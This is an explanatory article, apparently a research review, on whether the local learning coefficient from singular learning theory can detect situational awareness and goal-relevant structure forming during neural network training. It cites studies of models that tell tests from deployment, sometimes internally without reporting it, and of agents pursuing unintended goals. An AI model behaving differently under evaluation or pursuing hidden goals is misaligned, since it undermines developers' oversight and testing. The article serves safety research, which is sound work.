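# Detecting when situational awareness and goal-relevant structure form during neural network training

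## What is to be detected and what the learning coefficient measures

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in many small steps that move the network's outputs toward a better score, and nobody designs the resulting computations. Developers learn what a finished model does mainly by testing it, but tests have two known weaknesses. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. A model that behaves well throughout training may also be pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, which shows only when circumstances change.

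Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the shape of the set of parameter settings that score almost as well as the setting that training has reached. Some researchers propose to track that shape while a model trains, hoping that it changes measurably when the model acquires knowledge of its own situation or an internal structure that determines its goal. Their main instrument is the local learning coefficient.

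### Situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model, and of how its developers train and test it, together with its ability to act on that knowledge. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe it as the skill, which comes in degrees, of identifying which general knowledge applies to oneself and using it to choose actions. They treat it as something to test by behaviour, and distinguish it from awareness as philosophers and psychologists discuss it. For example, the fact that companies pay people to rate chatbot answers is general knowledge, but it becomes part of a chatbot's situational awareness when the chatbot shapes its answers to suit those raters.

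Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, give a stricter definition. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build models of its kind, can recognize which stage of that process it is in, and knows that all of this applies to itself. They give the example of an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but does nothing about it until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

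Situational awareness is easier to measure if we separate whether a model knows facts about itself, whether it can tell tests from deployment, and whether it acts on either kind of knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides it in much the same way. One of its examples is a prompt that asks for an answer in German if the reader is an AI and in English otherwise. To answer in German, the model must know that it is an AI and act on that knowledge, so a failure does not show which was missing.

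There is good evidence that a model can have some of these abilities without others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 openly available language models. In one, the model judged whether a chat transcript came from a test or from real use. The score was the chance that a random test transcript ranks above a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing. Of the 37 models, 24 beat chance; the best reached 0.714, against 0.819 for people. Much of the models' success was sensitivity to formatting. On prompts that varied test-like format independently of actual purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and one Gemma model with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Classifiers that read the internal activations still separated test from deployment at above 0.98, even under rewordings that pushed the models' own answers below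 chance, so a network can evidently contain the distinction without reporting it. Only one of fifteen correlations between the different measures of awareness was significant.

Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a reasoning model's written remarks that it is probably in a test have little causal effect on its benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks raise the refusal rate of the model Kimi K2.5 on one safety benchmark.

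*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that, in tests of self-knowledge, a model may recognize a public benchmark because it memorized it, or describe itself correctly because it learned the sentence in training. To determine when situational awareness forms during a training run, researchers therefore have to name the ability they are testing and rule out that the model passed through memorization.

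Situational awareness may also not form at a single point in training. Cotra (2023), in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, expected the concept to break down into finer measurements and saw no sharp line between an unaware model and an aware one. She compared it with arithmetic, where small language models had memorized scattered sums and larger ones came to use something closer to a procedure. On this view, situational awareness as a whole develops gradually, though a particular skill within it could still appear quickly.

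### Goal-relevant structure

Goal-relevant structure is the internal computation that determines which outcome a model's behaviour tends toward. It matters most when training rewards several outcomes equally, because the training score then does not indicate which of them the model will pursue in other situations.

The standard example of goal-relevant structure comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. Placing the coin randomly in just 2%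 of the training levels greatly improved the result. Goal-relevant structure is whatever in the original network made the agent head for the end rather than the coin.

Competence is separate from goals. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with one learned part that predicts what each action leads to and another that scores the predicted results. Better predictions make the agent more capable, but if the scoring is wrong, they also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. Most networks aren't divided this clearly, but researchers still use the distinction when they define failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a case only if the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting and its behaviour fits some other goal instead. If an agent falls into a pit on the way to the coin, the fall is not evidence about its goal.

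Goal-relevant structure concerns which goal a model pursues. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how fully a model pursues a goal someone has set for it. The paper defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities toward a given goal, and estimates it by comparing performance on a whole task with performance on its subtasks.

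Then there is behaviour that merely looks goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues turn the question into a comparison of two explanations. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what an agent saw and did. One explanation supposes that it was pursuing some reward function R; the other supposes a mere device d that ran a fixed rule:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ given R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ given d) × prior(d)

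Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent explanation fits better on average in the new setting while the intended reward stays low. This definition depends only on behaviour, which rarely singles out one goal. For example, "move right" and "move toward a tall wall that faces left" both explain the CoinRun result, and the team needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

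Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system has a particular goal. A system that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it. In their experiment, a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigated small grids to reach a goal square. In some grids they left a key but removed the door it opened. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. An observer who saw only the trajectories might conclude that the model had a goal of collecting keys, but a distracting symbol in the prompt also explains them.

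Ngo and colleagues reserve "planning towards internally-represented goals" for a policy that consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. Goal-relevant structure need not involve prediction, but it must be inside the network. An internal preference for moving right qualifies if it makes the agent go past the coin. A convincing demonstration would be to alter that computation and show that the agent goes somewhere else with its skills intact.

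### Loss, checkpoints and degeneracy

The loss is a number that measures how badly a model's outputs fit its data. For a language model, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. Every setting of the parameters has a loss, so we can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction per parameter. Training moves the parameters downhill, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point along the way.

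Degeneracy is the freedom to change parameters without changing the loss. For example, if a model's output depends on two parameters u and v only through their sum, adding 0.3 to u and subtracting 0.3 from v leaves the loss unchanged. Neural networks have many such degeneracies, many of them far less obvious. Degeneracy is also a matter of degree, because some parameters have almost no effect on the loss when changed slightly but do affect it when changed more.

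### The coefficient as a rate of shrinking

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, puts a number on this. Take a setting w₀ at a local minimum of the loss, where no nearby setting does better, and choose a small tolerance ε. Then ask, as Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, put it, how many parameters are almost as good as the best. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. This volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent of the shrinking:

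V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant. The exact law, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts from Watanabe, can also include a factor that is a power of log(1/ε). That factor changes more slowly than any power of ε and does not appear in the examples below.

With one parameter w and loss w², the loss is within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume is the length of that interval, 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The bottom of w⁴ is flatter, so more of the neighbourhood stays within ε of the minimum as ε shrinks.

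The next two examples have two parameters and include only settings within distance 1 of the minimum. If the loss is (u + v)², the good settings form a thin strip along the line u + v = 0, about 2 long and √(2ε) wide. Only the width shrinks with ε, so λ is again 1/2, although there are two parameters. If the loss is u² + v², both parameters matter separately, the good settings fill a disc of area πε, and λ is 1. The table shows how each region changes when the tolerance falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001.

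| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | Size at ε = 0.01 | Size at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinkage | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 10-fold | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2-fold | 1/4 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 0.28 | 0.028 | 10-fold | 1/2 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 100-fold | 1 |

The volume shrinks by a factor of 100^λ in every row. With a thousand independent quadratic directions, λ would be 500, and the same tightening would shrink the volume by a factor of 10^1000. If half of those directions had no effect on the loss, λ would be 250.

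*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a counting rule for the local learning coefficient (LLC), in which each independent quadratic direction adds 1/2, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and an unused direction adds nothing. The LLC is thus something like half of an effective parameter count. The rule applies when the loss is a sum of separate terms, but not when it is a product. For example, the loss u²v⁴ has λ = 1/4, not the 1/2 + 1/4 that counting both parameters would give.

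λ measures how quickly the interval shrinks as the tolerance tightens, not how wide the valley is. Replacing w² with 100w² makes the valley ten times narrower, with an interval of 0.02 at the looser tolerance and 0.002 at the tighter one. The interval still shrinks tenfold, so λ is still 1/2. Curvature changes the constant c but not the exponent. Older measures of flatness have the opposite limitation. They rely on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, and the second derivative at zero is zero both for w⁴ and for a parameter that does nothing. The former contributes 1/4 to the LLC and the latter contributes 0.

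Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information, as the number of additional bits needed to specify the good region when one halves an already small error. λ depends on both the model and the data distribution. For example, a part of the network used only for French text would add nothing to an LLC computed on text without French.

### Estimating it by a random walk

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues sample from it instead. They define a local posterior, a probability distribution over settings near the checkpoint w₀ that favours low loss:

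p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖² )

L is the loss on n data points, β an inverse temperature and γ the strength of a pull back toward w₀. The estimate of the LLC is then

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) over the local posterior − L(w₀))

In words: disturb the parameters in a controlled way, see how much the loss rises on average, and rescale.

The estimator recovers the exponent λ because the average excess loss under the posterior is proportional to λ. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβε), so the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ returns λ. For w² the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) and for w⁴ it is 1/(4nβ), so the estimator gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4, as long as γ is negligible.

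The averaging uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which is gradient descent with noise added:

1. Start the walk at the checkpoint, w = w₀.
2. Draw a small random batch of data. Compute the loss on it at w, record that loss, and compute the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Move w by (h/2) × (−nβ g + γ(w₀ − w)) plus random noise, where h is the step size and the noise in each parameter has mean zero and variance h.
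4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, and discard the early ones, before the recorded losses have levelled off.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w₀ and multiply by nβ.

Researchers usually run several such walks and average the results; Hoogland and colleagues used 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint of a small language model. The noise pushes the parameters equally in every direction. The walk drifts freely in directions where the loss is flat, but where the loss constrains the parameters tightly, every push raises the loss and the gradient pulls the walk back. More degeneracy therefore means a smaller average rise in loss and a lower estimate of the learning coefficient.

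The temperature sets how far above the minimum the walk goes. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, based on a theorem of Watanabe's. For a million data points, log n is about 13.8, so nβ is about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues found it practical to sample at a higher temperature, replacing n with the batch size. With batches of 100, nβ is about 22, so an average rise of 0.1 in the loss adds 2.2 to the estimate. For the same λ, the hotter walk visits settings whose excess loss is over 3,000 times larger. It therefore measures the loss landscape at a much coarser scale than the definition, which takes the limit as ε goes to zero.

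The localization strength γ acts as a spring that ties the walk to the checkpoint. With too weak a spring the walk can slide into a deeper valley nearby, and the estimate may even turn negative. A strong spring distorts the answer in another way, as the one-parameter case shows. For loss w² the estimate becomes

λ̂ = 1/2 × nβ / (nβ + γ/2)

The estimate is about 1/2 when γ is much smaller than nβ. When γ equals 2nβ, it is 1/4, the value for w⁴. Replacing w² with a shallower valley in the same formula lowers the estimate further, so practical estimates depend somewhat on curvature even though λ does not.

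Lau and colleagues, and Furman and Lau, checked the estimates on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinear steps between them. A theorem gives the true learning coefficient for these networks, and the estimates matched it closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. True values are not available for ordinary deep networks, so Lau and colleagues compare relative values between models that share a context, such as training runs that differ only in learning rate.

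Tracking the LLC over training is also difficult because it is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is seldom at one. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator there anyway and report stable results when the localization is strong enough, but localization that strong can also affect the estimate. A bend in the LLC curve is better evidence that something changed than the curve's height is of the model's true λ.

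The free energy of a region of parameter space is roughly n × L(w₀) + λ × log n, where n is the number of samples, L(w₀) is the region's loss and λ is its LLC. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the Bayesian posterior. When n is small, a degenerate region (one with low λ) can have the lowest free energy despite a somewhat higher loss. As n grows, the loss term dominates, so the posterior can move to a region with lower loss and higher λ.

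### What the number leaves open

The LLC is one number for the whole network, so it does not identify which computation changed. Different structures can have the same LLC, as w² and (u + v)² do. A rise of 5 could come from the model learning a rule of grammar or a fact about its own training. If one mechanism forms while another simplifies, their effects on the LLC may cancel.

A solution with a low learning coefficient can still be complex in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter w that blends two functions, w⁸ times the identity plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The identity is the simpler function, but its coefficient in this model is 1/2, while the lookup table's is 1/16, because the loss is very flat near w = 0, where the model implements the lookup table. The LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a solution within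 a particular architecture. Lau and colleagues think the LLC may match everyday simplicity better in real networks than in this example, but they leave the question for future work.

Hoogland and colleagues say that an advantage of the LLC is that it can reveal a change without anyone knowing in advance what to look for, but they acknowledge that the change still needs interpreting. Interpreting it takes behavioural tests or ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output to see how much the predictions depend on it. Two more specific measures help narrow the search. Refined LLCs focus on single components or chosen kinds of data, and susceptibilities track how a component responds to a small shift in the data.

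Two solutions with different goals but the same training reward, such as running to the coin and running to the end of the level, may well have different LLCs. Measuring degeneracy could then detect a switch between them that would not appear in the training reward, but it would not show which goal the agent had switched to.

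## The proposal to catch dangerous structure as it forms

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that tries to understand neural networks by following how their internal structure forms during training. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) described the programme's goal as building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) then set out the full plan.

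### The agenda of July 2023

Hoogland and colleagues proposed to study how a network's mechanisms develop during training, whereas most interpretability researchers take apart the finished network. Biologists similarly explain an animal's organs by following their development from the embryo. Hoogland and colleagues expected the network's development to consist largely of rapid changes, called phase transitions, and hoped to match these with jumps of the Bayesian posterior from one region of parameter space to another. Transitions are convenient to study because measurable quantities change sharply when they occur. The same transitions may also recur in different networks.

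The modest plan is to detect when structure changes, trace the change to a subset of the parameters, and work out how it fits with the rest of the network. Evaluators would then know when and where to look, and would not have to examine every checkpoint in full. In the ambitious version, developers intervene to stop misaligned values or deceptiveness from forming, or abort the training run. Situational awareness, in the narrow sense of whether a model can distinguish training from deployment, is on the authors' list of things that alignment proposals need interpretability to detect.

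Timaeus, a nonprofit research organization, launched in October 2023 to pursue this agenda. Its founders hoped that finding and understanding transitions would lead to evaluations that keep dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours from developing. Timaeus later recalled that its founders did not know at the start how common transitions were or whether they could detect them.

### How the agenda changed

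Timaeus first revised the proposal in February 2024, when it reported that the transitions it had found in small transformers were not necessarily fast as measured in training steps, and began to call them developmental stages. It still expected only some structure to form in stages, but enough to make the approach worthwhile. A month later, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (2024) set the next goal of building tools that show where circuits form, how they connect and what they implement, as well as when they form. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a computation.

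By February 2025 Timaeus had divided its work into "reading", which means inferring a network's internal structure from the geometry of its loss, and "writing", which means choosing training data so that the right structure forms. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "patterning" for writing. In his September talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) described an early experiment of this kind, in which a colleague altered the training data to try to remove one learned feature, as biologists knock out a gene to learn what it does.

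Watching for transitions had become one part of a larger programme, but outsiders still described the programme by its original aim. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* (2025), an entry in a yearly survey of AI safety research, says the theory of change is to catch developmental moments, predict when dangerous capabilities will emerge and intervene as early as possible.

In June 2026, Timaeus researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new nonprofit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). It soon renamed itself Resolution, and in July it announced a $160 million grant in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Singular learning theory is one of several approaches it is pursuing, alongside methods for supervising models more capable than their supervisors.

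### Five premises

For the original proposal to work on situational awareness or on a goal, five things have to be true:

1. The structure forms within a bounded interval of training.
2. Its formation changes the geometry of the loss that researchers measure.
3. An estimator registers the change.
4. Researchers can attribute the change to that structure.
5. The signal comes early enough to act on.

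Evaluators need only the first three to know when to look. They need the fourth to know what they have found, and stopping or correcting a training run requires all five.

### Whether the structure forms in a bounded interval

The first way the programme could fail, according to Hoogland and colleagues, is that few important structures form in transitions. Induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time) might form this way, while almost everything else accumulates gradually, with nothing to mark the change.

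Self-knowledge seems likely to grow gradually. A model can pick up facts about AI companies, training methods and chatbots one at a time, as it does with any other subject. Applying those facts to itself is the step that could plausibly happen quickly. The premise is therefore more believable for a specific mechanism than for situational awareness as a whole.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Hoogland and colleagues that they had understated their case. He argued that when a network changes slowly, outside observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to respond. Extrapolation fails when the changes are sudden, he said, so safety researchers most need to detect those. If he is right, it matters less if a detector misses gradual changes.

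Wentworth's argument is a good one for changes that show in behaviour. But outside observers can also miss a slow internal change, because nobody tests for it or the model's answers don't reveal it. They would have missed it in the models whose activations separated tests from deployment when their answers did not. Once Timaeus had replaced fast transitions with stages of any length, the argument from suddenness no longer covered everything the method detects. The premise also became easier to satisfy and less informative, since a stage that lasts a fifth of the training run gives evaluators only a rough idea of when to look.

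### Whether the measured loss changes

Hoogland gives a simple example of how structure appears in the geometry of the loss landscape. If a neuron always outputs zero, the weights that carry its output onward can take any value without affecting the loss. When training makes the neuron active, those weights begin to affect the loss. The network becomes less degenerate, and its local learning coefficient (LLC) rises.

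How much the loss landscape changes depends on how often the new structure affects a prediction. Suppose one token (a word or word fragment) in 10,000 concerns the model itself, and self-knowledge lowers the loss on each such token by one nat. A nat is the unit of −log p with natural logarithms, so a drop of one nat means the model gives the correct token about 2.7 times as much probability. The average loss then falls by 0.0001 nats.

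That is still enough to make the structure worth learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free energy formula to calculate when the Bayesian posterior switches from a simple solution to a more accurate, more complex one. The switch comes when

n / log n = (increase in λ) / (decrease in loss)

If self-knowledge adds 10 to the LLC, λ, the right-hand side is 100,000 and n is about 1.4 million. If each token counts as an independent sample, 1.4 million samples are a tiny fraction of what a large language model trains on.

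Measuring the change is harder. Suppose the estimator's random walk wipes out the self-knowledge, which raises the loss by 0.0001 nats. The LLC estimate multiplies that increase by nβ. Practical estimates use an nβ of about 22, so the increase adds only 0.0022 to the LLC, too little to notice. At the theoretical setting for a million data points, nβ is about 72,000 and the same increase adds 7.2. Whether a researcher detects the structure could therefore depend on the temperature used.

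The obvious remedy is to compute the loss only on tokens that concern the model. The loss on those tokens drops by a full nat, and even the hotter walk could register a change of up to 22. But the LLC could then no longer reveal a change nobody thought to look for. Anyone who can pick out the right tokens can also plot the ordinary loss on them and see the same one-nat drop without any sampling. The geometric measurement is then worth making only if it adds something, such as where in the network the change happened or whether the model memorized its answers.

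Goals raise a different difficulty because, if two of them earn the same training reward, only a difference in λ separates them. Ignoring smaller terms, the posterior favours the simpler solution by odds of n^Δλ, where n is the number of samples and Δλ is the difference in λ. With a million samples and a Δλ of 1/2, the odds are 1,000 to 1. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a harder case, in which the aligned solution fits the data better but is more complex, so a simpler misaligned solution dominates for part of training.

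If training favours the simpler goal from the start, there may be no later switch to detect. An agent might head for the end of the level as soon as it can play, so the only transition would be learning to play. The theory is also least developed for such agents. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, most existing results assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, whereas in reinforcement learning (training by reward) the agent's actions help determine which data it sees next.

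### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The theorems of singular learning theory describe a Bayesian posterior, which spreads over all parameter settings and can shift its weight from one region to a distant one as data accumulate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, moves a single setting in small steps and must pass through the settings in between. Hoogland and colleagues conceded this difference, comparing a training run to a single particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. They nonetheless conjectured that most rapid changes in training correspond to jumps of the posterior, because the same loss landscape governs both.

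Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who reviewed the agenda favourably, considered this link one of two key pieces missing from the theory. Ideal Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so gradient descent cannot perform it exactly. She suggested extending the theory to a tractable algorithm that approaches Bayesian inference in the limit.

Critics of singular learning theory disagree about how much the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling matters. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, dismisses this objection, arguing that the two are empirically quite similar. A commenter on Skalse's post thought the difference was much more important than many people realize. Small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) sometimes memorize their examples even though a general solution is available, and the commenter saw no way to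 explain this without distinguishing the two processes.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, derive a partial connection. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. Within a small neighbourhood, the settings that training visits settle into the distribution

p_SGD(w) ∝ exp( −L(w) / D )

L is the loss, and D, which depends on the LLC, measures how freely training moves around the neighbourhood. Apart from the prior, the Bayesian posterior has the same form with n in place of 1/D. Gradient descent thus behaves like a Bayesian learner whose response to the data depends on which settings it can reach.

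The derivation assumes large batches, a setting close to a critical point of the loss, and an LLC that is roughly constant in the neighbourhood. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that the last condition tends to hold away from phase transitions. Their result therefore supports the Bayesian picture better between transitions than during the transitions themselves, which the 2023 agenda was meant to catch.

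The gap matters much less for detection than for prediction, where researchers want to use the theory to work out which solution training will reach, and when. The geometry around a checkpoint is a property of the loss there, whatever process led to it. If a new mechanism removes some degeneracy, the LLC can rise even if the posterior would not have jumped at that point.

### What the estimator registers

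Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, raises a problem that would remain even if training were perfectly Bayesian. The theory's predictions hold in the limit of unlimited data, and realistic networks have so many parameters that they may never get close to it. Exact degeneracy is also fragile. For example, the loss w⁴ has a λ of 1/4, but adding the tiny term 0.0001w² raises λ to 1/2, because the new term dominates close enough to zero. It dominates only where the excess loss is below about 10⁻⁸, so a practical random walk, which visits settings with an excess loss near 0.01, would still give an estimate close to 1/4.

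Real networks have many such near-degeneracies. Vaintrob considers the singular values of their weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. These values often decline smoothly, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−0.4), so the thousandth is still 6% of the first and no gap separates the directions that matter from the rest. He finds that treating the small values as zero, as the theory's approximation requires, predicts the wrong free energy.

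He still admires much of Timaeus's empirical work, and would describe its results in thermodynamic terms, as measurements of how a system responds to disturbance at a given temperature. This seems right, and it means the third premise can claim less. An estimate can register a real change in the network without being the λ of Watanabe's theorems, just as thermometers were useful before anyone had a theory of heat. But the theorems then no longer guarantee what the estimate means. Timaeus itself wrote in early 2025 that it had applied the techniques to models with billions of parameters, but had not yet established that they would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions or improve safety.

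### Attribution and false alarms

Researchers must trace a change in the whole network's LLC to its cause, which may not be confined to one part of the network. Hoogland and colleagues listed the possibility that transitions involve most of the model, so that researchers must reinterpret the entire network each time. They cited evidence against this possibility, namely that networks can learn well even when training is restricted to a very low-dimensional subspace. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single direction in parameter space can involve every parameter, so even a low-dimensional change can be spread across the network.

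Timaeus later developed tools, including refined LLCs, to try to solve this problem. Hoogland also proposes using influence functions to find the training examples responsible for a transition. These functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example were given more weight. An association between a transition and examples about AI would be a good lead, but researchers would still need behavioural tests and ablation to show that the model had applied the information to itself.

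Skalse's main criticism is also relevant to attribution. He argues that singular learning theory cannot explain why neural networks generalize well, because a low learning coefficient does not guarantee a simple function, as with the lookup table. The functions a network tends to learn depend on how its parameters map to functions, and the theory's general results do not describe that map.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the 2023 agenda, replied to Skalse that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalize at all. He agreed that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. He thought its present value lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, where Skalse also expected it to help. Skalse's criticism therefore does little to weaken the case for detection, but it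 undermines any inference that a falling LLC means a simpler goal in the everyday sense.

Monitoring for transitions could also produce too many alarms. Hoogland and colleagues recognized that transitions might happen almost constantly in some part of the network, with no effective way to sort them. An instrument that can detect an improvement of 0.0001 nats, as in the rare-token example, will also detect others of that size, and the last tenth of a nat of improvement in a training run could include 1,000 of them. Suppose one of the 1,000 is self-knowledge, and a follow-up test recognizes it 95% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Evaluators would get about 50 false alarms, and any given alarm would have roughly a 2% chance of being right.

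Small transitions are hard to see, so researchers will probably find mostly the large ones and won't be swamped by false alarms. But they would also miss small transitions, such as the formation of self-knowledge that affects one token in 10,000. The large transitions change how a network handles nearly all of its input, and many of them are visible without new tools.

How much false alarms matter depends on what developers do in response. Fifty false alarms are acceptable if each one triggers only an hour of automated tests and the detector also catches the real change, but developers will soon ignore the alarms if each one halts an expensive training run. A detector that would be useless for deciding when to abort training can therefore still be good enough for the more modest aim of directing evaluators' attention.

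### Acting in time

Mikhail Samin, commenting on the 2023 agenda, asked whether the researchers expected to find the conditions for a transition before it happened. He suspected that a network may build an algorithm gradually while it has almost no influence on the output, and that the change becomes visible only once the algorithm is accurate enough to be useful. If so, a detector that fires when the change becomes visible would miss most of the algorithm's formation. Murfet answered that training and test performance lag behind transitions, and that in a toy model the learning coefficient had indicated a transition earlier than performance did. He did not know whether it would do so early enough to catch structure when it starts to form. He guessed that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself.

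Before a model's release, developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, so a warning that arrives after the dangerous structure has formed may still be in time. They need earlier warning if the model can do harm during training, or if it starts to behave differently under evaluation, which makes the tests meant to confirm the warning less trustworthy. How much time they have depends on when language models acquire self-knowledge, which researchers have to establish by testing checkpoints directly.

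Computing the estimate need not cause much delay. With 20 walks of 200 steps, the setting used for a small language model, measuring 100 checkpoints takes 400,000 steps, but the walks can run in parallel on separate machines while training continues. Timaeus reports that a few hundred draws over a handful of walks are often enough even for large models. Working out what changed is likely to take longer, and the model may go through further transitions if training continues in the meantime.

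Even with a timely and correctly attributed signal, developers would still have to decide how to respond. Resolution's founders write that singular learning theory might show when intervening would most influence a model's behaviour (the "knobs"), but not what that behaviour should be (the settings). They hope to get the settings from research on supervising advanced models.

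## Small networks whose solutions are known

Researchers can judge a local learning coefficient (LLC) curve most easily in a network whose structure they can also see by other means. They can draw the solution of a toy autoencoder, read the solution of a list-sorting network from its weights, and check a grokking network on held-out data. None of these networks has self-knowledge or a goal, so experiments on them test only whether a new structure changes the geometry of the loss and whether the estimator detects the change.

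### Polygons in a toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied one with only 18 parameters. It takes six numbers, of which only one is non-zero at a time, squeezes them into two, and rebuilds six:

output = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

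W is a table with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six offsets called biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. Inputs whose arrows point in similar directions interfere with each other, so good solutions spread the arrows out.

Most of the solutions near which training lingers are regular polygons. In the pentagon, five arrows of length 1.17 point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth input. Biases of −0.28 cancel most of the interference between neighbouring arrows. The hexagon represents all six inputs, with arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. Other solutions include squares and variants in which the network always outputs the average value, 1/12, for an input it ignores.

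For the hexagon and pentagon, λ is half the number of constrained directions. The hexagon has 18 parameters and can rotate freely as a whole, which leaves 17 constrained directions and a λ of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias are also free, which removes three more constrained directions and lowers λ to 7.

| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
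| Square, with a constant guess for one ignored input | 0.104 | unknown | 5.8 (1.5) |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the sixth input | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

Chen and colleagues obtained these estimates by tuning the sampler's step size to each group of solutions and discarding random walks that moved to a better solution. They could not do this while following a training run because they did not know which solution would come next, and anyone monitoring an unfamiliar network would have the same difficulty. With one fixed setting (step size 0.001, γ = 1, 500 steps), the estimates for the most degenerate squares were negative, though still in the right order.

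During training, the loss plateaued near one solution, then dropped as the network moved to the next, for example from a square to the pentagon. The estimated LLC rose in a step at each drop. Only about a quarter of the 30 runs had such a transition, even though the researchers had started them near a square to make transitions more likely.

The LLC changed when the structure changed. It is hard to tell from these runs whether it changed slightly earlier, as Murfet recalled of a toy model, because the plotted LLC is smoothed over about 180 passes through the data. The LLC was not needed to detect the changes, since the loss dropped visibly each time, but it did show that each new solution constrained more of the parameters than the last.

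### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

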